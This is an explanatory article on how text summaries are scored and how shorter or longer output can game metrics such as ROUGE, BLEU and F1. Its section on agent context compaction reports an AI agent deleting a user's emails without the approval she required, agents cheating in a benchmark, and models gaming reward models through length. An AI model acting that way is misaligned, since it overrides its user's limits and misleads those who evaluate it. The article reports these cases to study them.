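# How Text Summaries Are Scored, and How Shorter Output Can Game the Scores

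## What must a summary do, and what counts as gaming its score?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn a long text, or several texts, into a short one that keeps what matters. The first systems date from the 1950s, and researchers now mostly use large language models. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, define the task as distilling the most important information in a source into an abridged version "for a particular user (or users) and task (or tasks)". Much of the difficulty is in fitting the summary to that user and task. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion, because what a summary should contain depends on who will read it and why. Two audiences with different interests may need different summaries of the same product report.

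Researchers score summaries by comparing them with a human-written reference summary, by asking people or language models to rate them, and by checking their claims against the source. Length affects nearly all of these scores, raising some and lowering others. Recall, the share of the needed content that a summary contains, never falls when a system adds text. Many judges also prefer longer summaries. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) reports a small trial in which human raters generally favoured systems with longer summaries, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists the same tendency in language models as verbosity bias. Precision, the share of a summary's content that is right, usually falls as text gets longer. Factuality checks therefore tend to give shorter output higher scores, as brevity scores do by definition.

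Even scoring methods of the same kind can differ in whether they give higher scores to longer or shorter summaries. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found that most versions of BARTScore and GPTScore, which use a language model to score summaries, scored longer summaries higher. Evaluators built on the T5 language model tended to score shorter ones higher, as did evaluators trained on one-sentence summaries.

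### Copying and rewriting

An extractive system copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive system writes new ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate both with a news story about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a 400-foot observation wheel in Orlando. Their extractive summary consists of three sentences from the article. All three are accurate, but they open with "the 36-year-old daredevil" and never introduce him by name, because the summary leaves out the sentence that did. The abstractive summary names him at once and combines his earlier walks, at the Grand Canyon, Niagara Falls and Chicago, into one sentence.

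Sentences copied from the source are as accurate as the source, but they can repeat one another and read as disconnected. Abstractive systems, which use new wording, can produce a tighter summary but can also make things up. *Neural Text Summarization*, by Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, gives an example. A news article described how Brady Olson, a teacher, tackled a student who had opened fire at a high school in Washington State. An abstractive system wrote that Olson had opened fire. Every word of the false sentence also occurs in the article, so counting shared words could not have revealed the error.

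### Unsupported claims and omissions

The sentence about Olson is an unsupported claim, which is a statement of fact that the source does not back. Many papers call this a hallucination. A summary can also fail by omission, which means leaving out a key fact. A key fact is a fact in the source that a good summary for the given reader should contain.

Both errors and omissions occur in ordinary use. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians who tried a tool for summarising patient charts. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate, but the specialist had written "severe". Another omitted a patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, which was listed in one of the source notes. The written comments on 147 summaries included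 46 remarks about missing information, 5 about hallucinated or erroneous information, and 6 complaining that a summary was too long.

That ratio of nine to one probably overstates the gap. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could take in only a few notes at a time, and the physicians were offering feedback rather than auditing every summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries of emergency department visits in which 47% contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. Kahl and colleagues cite another, on 450 clinical notes, with an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. These figures measure different things and can't be combined into one estimate, but omissions were more common than hallucinations in all three evaluations.

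Omissions are also harder to find than unsupported claims. A sceptical reader can look up a claim from the summary in the source. Lin and colleagues explain that a checker looking for omissions has no fixed set of claims to verify, and has to go through the source, decide which facts matter, and then see whether the summary covers them.

People do not readily agree on which facts those are. Kryściński and colleagues asked annotators to summarise 100 news articles, averaging about 17 sentences each, and to mark the sentences they had relied on. On average, at least three of an article's five annotators agreed on only 0.6 sentences. When the annotators were given a purpose, to answer three set questions in their summary, the figure rose to 1.4, which is still low.

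A human-written reference summary does not settle which facts are key either. The one for the Wallenda story mentions his great-grandfather's death but not the observation wheel. It also dates the death to 1978, a year that does not appear in the article as Zhang and colleagues print it. Any list of key facts is somebody's judgement about what a particular reader needs, and the scores below depend on that judgement.

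### Precision and recall in a small example

Precision and recall come from the study of search engines. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a textbook chapter, defines precision as the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall as the fraction of relevant documents that the engine retrieves. For summaries, one common adaptation is:

- claim precision = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary
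- key-fact recall = key facts in the summary ÷ key facts in the source

Suppose an inspector has written a 300-word report on a block of flats, and the building's manager wants a summary so she can order repairs. The report contains five key facts for her, such as a blocked fire exit, and five minor ones, such as the weather on the day of the inspection. Three systems each produce a summary.

Summary A has 60 words and makes six claims. Four are key facts, one is a minor fact, and one has no support in the report. Summary B has 12 words and makes one claim, the key fact that the fire exit is blocked. Summary C is empty.

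| Summary | Words | Claim precision | Key-fact recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.82 |
| B | 12 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0/0, undefined | 0/5 = 0 | undefined |

B has the higher precision, but A has the higher recall. The manager would usually want A, because it tells her about four of the five problems. The scores can't establish that A is better for her, though, because they give every claim the same weight. If A's unsupported claim is that the lift needs a new bulb, she makes an unnecessary call. If it is that the gas supply passed its test, she might have been safer with B.

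Summary C makes no claims, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and whoever writes the scoring program has to choose a value. If the programmer chooses 1 because an empty summary contains no errors, C ties with B and beats A. Search engine evaluation has long had a similar problem. Stanford NLP notes that normally more than 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to a query, so an engine that labels every document irrelevant has near-perfect accuracy but is useless.

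The last column of the table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which is 2PR/(P + R). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two unequal numbers, so it is hard to get a good F1 by maximising one measure and neglecting the other. Summary B's precision and recall have an ordinary average of 0.60, but its F1 is 0.33.

An evaluator who cares more about errors than omissions can use the weighted form, F = 1/(α/P + (1 − α)/R), where α is the weight on precision and α = 0.5 gives F1. With the numbers above, B scores higher than A only if α exceeds about 0.95. Computing F1 this way requires someone to list the key facts first. Precision alone takes less work because it needs no such list, but it doesn't count omissions.

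A shorter summary is sometimes better. If an editor cuts the unsupported claim from A, precision rises from 0.83 to 1.0, recall stays at 0.80, and the manager loses nothing. If the editor also cuts the minor fact and three of the key facts, precision stays at 1.0 but recall falls to 0.20. Gaming a metric means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. By that definition, replacing A with B to raise precision to 1.0 is gaming, but cutting only the unsupported claim from A is not.

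### Bias, selection and training

Gaming a score is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it in order to control something. The topic page *Goodhart's Law* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. The researchers respond by publishing flawed papers or splitting one paper into three.

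However, a metric can vary with length even when nobody is gaming it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each claim against Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google Search. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500, though nobody had rewarded the model for brevity. According to their follow-up experiments, the main cause was that the model ran out of the facts it could state most reliably and moved on to less reliable ones. That explanation may not apply to summarisation, where the source text supplies the facts.

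This pattern appears in work on patient records. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, evaluators checked summaries of intensive-care records and found four hallucinations in GPT-4's output, all of minor clinical significance, and none in that of ChatGPT or Llama 2. ChatGPT and Llama 2 had fewer chances to err because their summaries were less comprehensive and contained fewer factual statements. The simplest way to allow for such a bias is to hold length constant. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a comparison of human and machine summaries, does this by keeping only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and instructing the models to write 100 words.

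The bias causes harm when people use the score to choose between systems. Sun and colleagues re-examined 16 summarisers whose developers had compared them by ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference. A crude baseline that copies the first three sentences of an article averaged 85 words and scored 0.401. A neural system called pointer-cov averaged 62 words and scored 0.392, so it appeared worse. Sun and colleagues then divided each score by that of a program that picks sentences at random up to the same length. This gave the baseline 1.35 and pointer-cov 1.40. The paper acknowledges that short summaries beat the random program more easily, so the corrected order is also debatable. Still, a team that chose by the raw score might have discarded the better summariser, even if nobody had tuned either system to the metric.

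Training goes further, because it changes the output. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to score answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and optimising against it yields longer answers that are no better. *Penalizing Length* (2025) cites a related experiment in which a reward based only on length reproduced much of the improvement that developers had obtained from training on human preferences. A model can game a score this way without intending to, because training reinforces whatever output scored well.

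In that experiment, the pressure was towards longer text. A reward that only penalised unsupported claims would push a system towards shorter text, and could push it well outside the range of summaries on which anyone had tested the metric. *Embedded Agency* uses the term extremal Goodhart for cases where optimisation leaves the range in which a measure tracked the goal. Precision may be a fair guide to quality among 60-word summaries of the inspection report that cover much the same facts, but not for a blank page, which a system might produce if its developers rewarded it only for avoiding errors.

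## Why does scoring a summary by its length reward omission?

The compression ratio, the usual measure of how much a system has shortened a text, is the length of the summary divided by the length of the source. For the 300-word inspection report, the 60-word summary A has a ratio of 0.20, the 12-word summary B has 0.04, and the empty summary C has 0. A lower ratio means a shorter summary, but papers do not all define the term this way. Some invert the fraction, and *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) defines "compression rate" as the requested length divided by the produced length, which does not involve the source.

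Brevity is a real goal. The building's manager wants a summary because it takes less time to read than the report. Space can also be limited. Stergiadis, Belligoli and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting*, give the example of mobile apps, where a summary has to fit an element of a certain size. For language models, longer text uses more tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and a model can take in only so many at once. Models also tend to write more than the question needs. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models over 300 prompts that called for a very short reply, such as a single command. The median excess length differed between models by an order of magnitude.

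However, length can't serve as the score by itself. If a score only ever falls as a text gets longer, C, which has zero words, would get the best score. Some measures of conciseness avoid this by estimating how much of a text is unnecessary. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) has a language model shorten an answer in three ways, one of which is to delete as many words as possible while keeping the meaning, and then measures how much the answer shrank. This is a sensible test for redundancy, but the four key facts B omits would not affect the result. B has almost nothing left to delete, so it would probably look more concise than A.

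### Dividing by length, or charging for it

An evaluator could try to fix a length score by including a measure of content. One way is to divide the number of key facts by the number of words. Another is to subtract a penalty for each word from key-fact recall. The table shows both scores for the three summaries, with three penalty sizes for the second.

| Summary | Words | Key facts per word | Recall − 0.005 per word | Recall − 0.013 per word | Recall − 0.02 per word |
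|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4/60 = 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| B | 12 | 1/12 = 0.083 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| C | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B has more key facts per word than A because it uses 12 words for its one fact, while A uses an average of 15 for each of its four. Part of the difference is padding. If an editor cut 20 words from A by removing its minor fact and its unsupported claim, A would score 0.10, with four key facts in 40 words, and overtake B. But the editor could also shorten B to "Fire exit blocked", which scores 0.33 with one fact in three words. A could match that only by fitting its four facts into 12 words. Adding a fact raises the ratio only if it takes fewer words than the existing facts do on average, so the highest score goes to a summary containing only the fact that takes the fewest words to state.

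A small length penalty keeps A ahead of B. With a penalty of λ per word, A scores 0.80 − 60λ and B scores 0.20 − 12λ. They tie when λ is 0.60/48 = 0.0125, and above that B is ahead. Once λ passes 0.20/12 ≈ 0.0167, B's score is negative and the empty summary, which scores 0, beats it.

A penalty that works for one source may fail for another, even if it is well below 0.0125 per word. Each of the report's five key facts adds 0.20 to recall, so at a penalty of 0.005 per word, including a fact raises the score if it takes fewer than 40 words. If the inspector's next report contains 20 key facts, each adds only 0.05, and the limit falls to 10 words. The 12-word sentence about the fire exit would then lower the score, and if every other fact also took more than 10 words, an empty summary would score highest. Within a single report, the penalty also discourages including facts that need a condition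 or an exception to be stated correctly, because they take more words.

### A length-aware metric

Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, proposes a more elaborate ratio, the normed index of retention, or NOIR:

NOIR = ln(summary tokens ÷ source tokens) ÷ ln(D)

D measures how similar the summary and the source are in meaning. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and D is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is close to 1 when the texts mean the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

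The formula comes from imagining a summariser that works in steps, each multiplying the length by k and the similarity by d. After N steps, the logarithms of the overall changes in length and similarity are N ln k and N ln d. Dividing the first by the second cancels N and leaves ln k ÷ ln d. A summariser that loses meaning at a steady rate therefore gets the same score wherever it stops. This means NOIR measures how efficiently a summariser shortens a text rather than whether enough meaning is left for the reader.

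Genuine summaries in Foland's data scored 4.55 on average, so each halving of the length kept about 86% of the similarity. To reach that average, a summary with A's compression ratio would need a similarity of 0.70, but one with B's would need only 0.49. Even shorter texts would need less. Foland notes that the similarity of randomly paired texts can be as high as 0.2. A single word with that similarity to the 300-word report would score about 3.5, which is well within the range of the genuine summaries. If the word were "inspection" and its similarity were 0.3, it would score 4.7, which is above the average.

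Foland's tests do not rule this out. He had a language model summarise 456 paragraphs, then summarise each summary, and then reduce the result to one sentence. Genuine pairs of text and summary scored far higher than mismatched pairs, which averaged 0.35. NOIR scores therefore usually show whether a summary belongs to its source, but a summary that left out the blocked fire exit would still belong to the inspection report. One person also ranked 15 summaries, and that ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with NOIR's. With so few summaries, chance could easily produce a correlation that large. The 15 summaries had compression ratios from 0.2 to 0.8, so none was nearly as short as B.

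### Equal lengths, budgets and thresholds

People who rate quality can be biased in the other direction. Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2011), in *Evaluating sentence compression*, studied systems that shorten single sentences, usually by deleting words. Judges rated the results from 1 to 5 for grammar and for how much of the meaning survived. When one system shortened 250 sentences at a series of compression ratios, both ratings fell steadily as the output got shorter. Even when the researchers shortened 50 sentences by hand, the ratings dropped sharply once less than 40% of the words remained.

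A difference of 5 percentage points in the ratio could change a rating by as much as 0.1, enough to affect published comparisons. Clarke and Lapata's system had beaten McDonald's on meaning by 3.76 to 3.50, but it kept 78% of the words and McDonald's kept 69%. When Napoles and colleagues ran both at about 64%, McDonald's system led by 3.94 to 3.83, though the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers still run into the problem. *Cmprsr* (2025) reports that its system for shortening prompts scored lower on some summarisation tests because it compressed the text more than the tests required.

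Napoles and colleagues recommend calling one system better than another only if it does better at the same compression ratio, or at least as well with shorter output. This rule prevents a system from winning just by writing more. Whether it also prevents a system from winning by omission depends on how quality is measured. A has higher key-fact recall than B but is longer, so neither wins under the rule. If quality is measured by claim precision instead, B wins because it scores 1.00 to A's 0.83 and is shorter.

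An evaluator can instead set a maximum length and rank the summaries that fit by their content alone, as the organisers of the DUC summarisation evaluations did when they fixed lengths. With a limit of 60 words and key-fact recall as the measure of content, A beats B by 0.80 to 0.20, and B gets no credit for the 48 words it did not use. A system can still game this score by filling spare room with guesses, or by cramming in facts as fragments that the manager can't follow. If the limit is only 12 words, B may be the best summary anyone could write, and whoever set the limit is then responsible for the omissions.

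Another option is to ask for the shortest text that meets a content threshold, say four of the five key facts. A passes, while B and C fail, and an editor has a reason to cut A's minor fact and unsupported claim. But including a fifth key fact has no benefit under this rule, so a system tuned to this score would leave out whichever one took the most words, even if it was the most dangerous to omit. The evaluator can require certain facts, but must first decide which matter most.

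Borisov and colleagues use a threshold of this kind for chatbots. They wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each prompt and count only the characters in a model's reply beyond that answer's length. A wrong reply of the same length also has no excess characters, so the count needs a separate check for correctness.

Some systems treat being too short as an error. *ZipRL* (2026), a method for training models to compress text, penalises output that is too short or too long for a chosen level of compression. Length has a weight of 0.3 in its score, and keeping relevant keywords from the source has the largest weight, 0.4. An empty summary would therefore score poorly, but a summary could keep the words "fire exit" without mentioning that the exit is blocked.

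Song, Wang and colleagues (2021) warn in *A New Approach to Overgenerating and Scoring Abstractive Summaries* that very short summaries can mislead readers about the source. Their system writes several summaries of exactly specified lengths, and a second model selects among them. The second model's training data included deliberately incomplete summaries as bad examples, such as "Increase in March", cut from a headline about bank deposits in Hong Kong.

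### Training a model to stop

A length limit is only useful if the system can keep to it, and language models often do not. Stergiadis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise news articles in at most 250 characters, and 77% of its summaries were too long. To address this, they changed how a smaller model learns to stop.

A language model ends a text by producing a special end-of-text token. During training, the model receives a loss for each token in the example summary, which is large when the model gave the correct token a low probability. The end token is only one of dozens or hundreds, so it has little effect on the average. Stergiadis and colleagues count it W times:

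loss = −(1 ÷ (N + W − 1)) × Σ wₙ ln pₙ

N is the number of tokens, pₙ is the model's probability for the correct token at position n, and wₙ is W for the end token and 1 for every other token. In a 60-token summary, the end token makes up 1.7% of the total weight when W is 1, 14% when W is 10, and 94% when W is 1,000.

With W at 10, the share of over-long summaries from the model Llama-2-7B fell from 7.6% to 1.8%. Its score on ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts two-word sequences, fell only slightly, from 17.3 to 17.0. With W at 1,000, no summary was too long, but ROUGE-2 dropped to 12.2. Part of that drop may come from how ROUGE treats short text. The method brought no improvement on a set of BBC articles with varying length limits.

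The extra weight penalises a model for failing to stop where the example stops, but adds no penalty for stopping too soon. The study's main measure, the percentage of summaries over the limit, is also one-sided, since a system that wrote nothing would get a perfect 0%. Stergiadis and colleagues also report ROUGE and another quality score, which revealed the damage at W = 1,000.

### Shortening an AI agent's working context

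An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task by itself, running commands and reading the results. Its instructions and everything it has done so far make up its context, which eventually becomes too long for the model to take in. Most agent software handles this with compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the agent continues from the summary alone. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine and often happens well before the context is full. The saving in tokens is visible immediately, but an omission may not show until the agent needs the missing information, and by then the full text may no longer be available.

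Some of the harm from omission appears in the agent's performance. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports that agents passed fewer tests as their context budget shrank. The share of tasks they completed on all three attempts fell faster than the share they completed at least once, so they lost reliability faster than capability. They also took more steps, which uses up some of the tokens that compression saves.

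Researchers have therefore started to judge compaction by what the agent can do afterwards. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) shortens the context partway through a task and tests whether the agent can still finish. *ACON* (2025) compares runs that succeeded with the full context against runs that failed with a compressed one, and a language model uses the differences to rewrite the compression instructions. Both approaches act as content thresholds based on task success instead of a list of key facts. They detect that a rule was lost only if breaking it counts as failing the task.

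Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that agents can lose rules while their scores stay the same. Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were nearly the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted almost two, although the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. An agent can recover its progress by re-reading its own files, but the rules were only in the context. The missing rules did not explain the cheating observed, because it began before the first compaction.

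A similar pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 17%. The researchers mostly tested smaller models, and they inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long conversations, many of them stitched together from separate sessions on similar topics. This is probably a harder test than ordinary use. The results also depended on the compression ratio. In one set of conversations, the best methods kept about 90% of the instructions when the context was 10,000 tokens long. They kept far fewer at 100,000 tokens, where the summaries were about the same length and the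 ratio was therefore about a tenth as large.

An incident in February 2026 prompted their study. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them anyway. Yue said the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, as Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", which made the agent lose her instruction. She added that she might have missed something in the agent's settings. If she is right, a context limit caused the omission. This was not gaming, because no score was rewarding the agent for a shorter summary.

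Training could turn the same omission into a way of gaming the score. If developers reward a model for saving tokens and finishing tasks, keeping a rule that isn't needed to finish uses tokens without adding to the reward. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a reward for the final result gives only indirect guidance on what each summary should contain, because so much happens between the summary and the result.

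Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with a simulated inbox. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. Their remedy exempts such instructions from compression. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. This kept over 90% of the instructions in their main tests. However, an agent can still ignore an instruction in its context. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

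## How do overlap scores work, and how does length change them?

An overlap score counts the words, or short runs of words, that a summary shares with a reference summary. It uses the reference's wording as a proxy for the key facts, so nobody has to list them first. The usual overlap score is ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations. BERTScore extends the idea to different words with similar meanings.

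Researchers turned to these scores because human evaluation is slow. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation would take over 3,000 hours at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarisation evaluations sponsored by a US government agency. A program can compare the same summaries with their references almost instantly.

Suppose a colleague of the inspector writes a 50-word reference summary of the report on the flats. Summary A shares 30 of its 60 words with the reference, and B shares 10 of its 12. C is still empty.

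### Three versions of ROUGE

ROUGE-1 counts single words. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. If m is the number of shared words, c the length of the summary and r the length of the reference, then:

- recall = m ÷ r
- precision = m ÷ c
- F1 = 2m ÷ (c + r)

The last line is the harmonic mean of the other two, simplified.

| Summary | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
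|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.545 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

B scores higher on precision and lower on recall and F1, as it did when the scores were based on claims and key facts. Even if all 12 of its words matched, its F1 would be only 24/62, or 0.39. If the reference has an ordinary length, then, a system can't get a high ROUGE F1 by writing almost nothing.

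With a short reference, the same two summaries would score differently, and B would be far ahead. Suppose the colleague had written only a 12-word headline about the fire exit. If A contained all 12 words, it would score 24/72, or 0.33. If B contained 10 of them, it would score 20/24, or 0.83.

ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. A text of c words contains c − 1 such pairs, so with m₂ shared pairs, F1 is 2m₂ ÷ (c + r − 2). ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, recall (R) is L ÷ r and precision (P) is L ÷ c. Lin combines them as:

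F = (1 + β²)RP ÷ (R + β²P)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and a larger β gives recall more weight. The DUC evaluations used a β so large that the score was simply recall.

Lin compares the versions using the reference sentence "police killed the gunman". The first candidate is "police kill the gunman" and the second is "the gunman kill police". Each shares three of its four words with the reference, so ROUGE-1 gives both 0.75. Each also shares one pair of adjacent words, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives both 0.33. Only ROUGE-L separates them, giving the first 0.75 and the second 0.50. That is still a high score for a sentence that reverses who killed whom, and none of the three versions checks whether a summary is true.

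### When cutting a passage raises the score

Deleting words from a summary can't add a match, so it never raises recall. But it raises precision whenever the deleted passage has a smaller share of words that match the reference than the whole summary does.

The rule for F1 takes slightly more work. Suppose an editor deletes d words, k of which match the reference. F1 changes from 2m ÷ (c + r) to 2(m − k) ÷ (c + r − d). The new score is higher exactly when:

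k ÷ d < m ÷ (c + r) = F1 ÷ 2

Cutting a passage raises ROUGE-1 F1 if the share of its words that match the reference is below half the current F1. Summary A has an F1 of 0.545, so its threshold is about 0.27. Cutting ten words that include two matches leaves 28 matches in 50 words and raises F1 to 0.56. Cutting ten words that include three matches lowers it to 0.54.

Those ten words might be "A handrail on the third floor has come off completely." If the colleague left the handrail out of the reference, perhaps only "on" and "the" would match, and deleting the sentence would raise A's score even though the manager would lose a warning she needs. The same could happen if the reference described the handrail in different words, such as "banister missing upstairs". A system that learned to make such cuts would be gaming ROUGE by the definition used earlier.

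Adding a passage can also raise F1, if the passage's match rate is above half the current score. Summaries with lower scores are therefore easier to improve this way. B's F1 is 0.32, so adding any text in which more than 16% of the words match would raise it. Common words can reach that rate without adding any information. If the reference contains "the" four more times than B does, adding "the the the the" to the end of B raises its F1 from 0.32 to 0.42.

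Lin's data suggest that common words can distort comparisons between real systems too. In one DUC task, 14 systems each wrote 100-word summaries of groups of documents. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and human scores was 0.48 when every word counted and 0.86 when very common words were ignored. The gain was smaller in later years of the same task. ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, would give no credit for a string of repeated words, since the reference contains no such pairs.

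Mu and Lim reported in 2022 that strings of text that were not summaries scored competitively with real summarisers. An overlap score can be a fair guide to the quality of genuine summaries and still fail on text that nobody would write as a summary.

### BLEU and the brevity penalty

BLEU is based on precision, so its designers had to deal with very short output from the start. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues measure the share of a translation's sequences of one to four words that occur in one or more human translations. They also limit how often a repeated word can match. Without the limit, a translation that repeated "the" seven times would have a precision of 7/7 against a reference about a cat on a mat. With the limit, the translation's precision is 2/7, because "the" occurs only twice in the reference.

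The limit does not penalize a translation for being too short. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the candidate "of the", where the correct translation is a full sentence about the army obeying the party. Both words and the pair they form occur in the references, so the candidate has perfect precision for single words and for pairs, and it is too short to contain any longer sequences.

Recall would normally catch this, but BLEU allows several references, and each may translate the same word differently. A translator should choose one of "always", "invariably" and "perpetually", and recall measured against all the references at once would give more credit for using all three. Papineni and colleagues therefore multiply the precision score by a brevity penalty:

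- penalty = 1, if c > r
- penalty = e^(1 − r/c), if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the closest reference. For the translation "of the", the closest references have 16 words, so the penalty is e^(−7), which reduces the score to less than a thousandth of its former value. Papineni (2002) writes in a separate short paper, *Machine Translation Evaluation*, that the penalty "acts like a cheating detector".

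BLEU would also penalize summary B for being too short. Using single words only, A's precision is 0.50, and it has no length penalty because it is longer than the reference. B's precision is 0.83, but the penalty multiplies that by e^(1 − 50/12), or 0.042, which gives a score of 0.035. Once a text is no longer than its reference, cutting words never raises this one-word version of BLEU, even if none of those words match, because the loss from the penalty is always at least as large as the gain in precision. Cutting words from a text that is already shorter than its reference can still raise its ROUGE F1.

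The penalty can miss individual summaries that are too short. Papineni and colleagues add up the lengths over the whole test set before computing it, to avoid punishing small deviations on short sentences. Suppose a system summarises two reports, each with a 50-word reference, and writes 12 words for one and 90 for the other. The total is 102 words against 100 in the references, so there is no penalty, though the first summary may omit nearly everything.

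A bigger obstacle to using the penalty for summaries is choosing r. A translation has to convey the whole source, so its proper length varies little, but a summary can reasonably be half or twice as long as the reference, depending on what the reader wants. Sun and colleagues considered a similar penalty for summaries and rejected it because using it means assuming that the reference length is ideal.

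### How summarisation lost its length limit

The DUC evaluations avoided most of these difficulties by fixing the length. Lin lists tasks with targets of about 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 words. When every summary has the same length, precision and recall both depend only on the number of matches, so they rank the systems in the same order. Recall was then safe to use, as long as evaluators cut off any text beyond the limit. Sun and colleagues found that the most cited summarisation papers from 2000 to 2015 all compared systems at equal length, although two fixed the number of sentences instead of words.

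Lin also tested ROUGE under these conditions. For 100-word summaries of single news articles, the correlation between systems' ROUGE scores and their human scores was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 in the 2001 DUC data, and between 0.95 and 0.99 in the 2002 data. For ten-word summaries, the correlation reached 0.96 with ROUGE-1 but only about 0.75 with ROUGE-2.

People often trust ROUGE because of those correlations, but it was later used for comparisons they don't cover. The human judges estimated recall by going through a human-written summary unit by unit and judging how much of each unit the system's summary covered. The correlations therefore show that ROUGE's recall agreed with people's estimates of recall among summaries of similar length. They are not evidence that ROUGE F1 can compare a 45-word summary with an 85-word one.

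That kind of comparison became normal from about 2015, when researchers began to use neural networks that set the length of their own output. Sun and colleagues do not consider this a mistake in itself. They cite earlier findings that people want summaries of different lengths depending on what they are looking for, and that variable-length summaries worked better when people had a task to do.

But recall was no longer usable, because a system could raise it by writing more. A summary that copied the whole inspection report would contain nearly every word of the reference. In 2016, Nallapati and colleagues proposed F1 instead, and Sun and colleagues quote their reason: "Full-length F1 solves this problem since it can penalize longer summaries." According to Sun and colleagues, the rest of the field adopted F1 without further discussion.

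Researchers could have kept fixed lengths and tested each system at several. Most early evaluations of that kind ended because people assumed that each length needed its own set of references. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, checked this assumption on two older datasets. They found that references of a single length were competitive for judging summaries of several lengths, so the supposed need for extra references may never have been a good reason to stop.

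### What F1 does as summaries get longer

Sun and colleagues tested whether F1 penalises longer summaries. They used CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news articles with short human-written highlights as references. Three simple programs produced summaries at target lengths from 50 to 300 words. One copied the opening of the article, one picked sentences at random, and the third, TextRank, picked the sentences that had the most in common with the others. They also forced a neural network to write summaries at different lengths, up to about 150 words.

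As expected, recall rose and precision fell as summaries got longer. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined slowly. No system did better beyond 100 words than it had with shorter summaries. Below 100 words, the systems' curves crossed, so which system looked better could depend on how much each one wrote.

The deletion rule explains this shape. When a program picks sentences at random, its match rate stays about the same at first as the summary gets longer. If that rate is q, the F1 is 2qc ÷ (c + r), which increases with c even though the added sentences are no better chosen than the earlier ones. Eventually the summary has used up the words it can match, and new text matches less often. At an F1 of 0.40, the score starts to fall once fewer than 20% of the added words match.

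F1 penalises long summaries only past a certain length, which the systems that researchers were comparing had not reached. The 16 summarisers that Sun and colleagues re-examined produced summaries with average lengths of 43 to 85 words. Over that range, length alone raised the random program's ROUGE-1 F1 from 0.245 to 0.296. This gain of five points on the usual 100-point scale is larger than many of the differences between the real systems.

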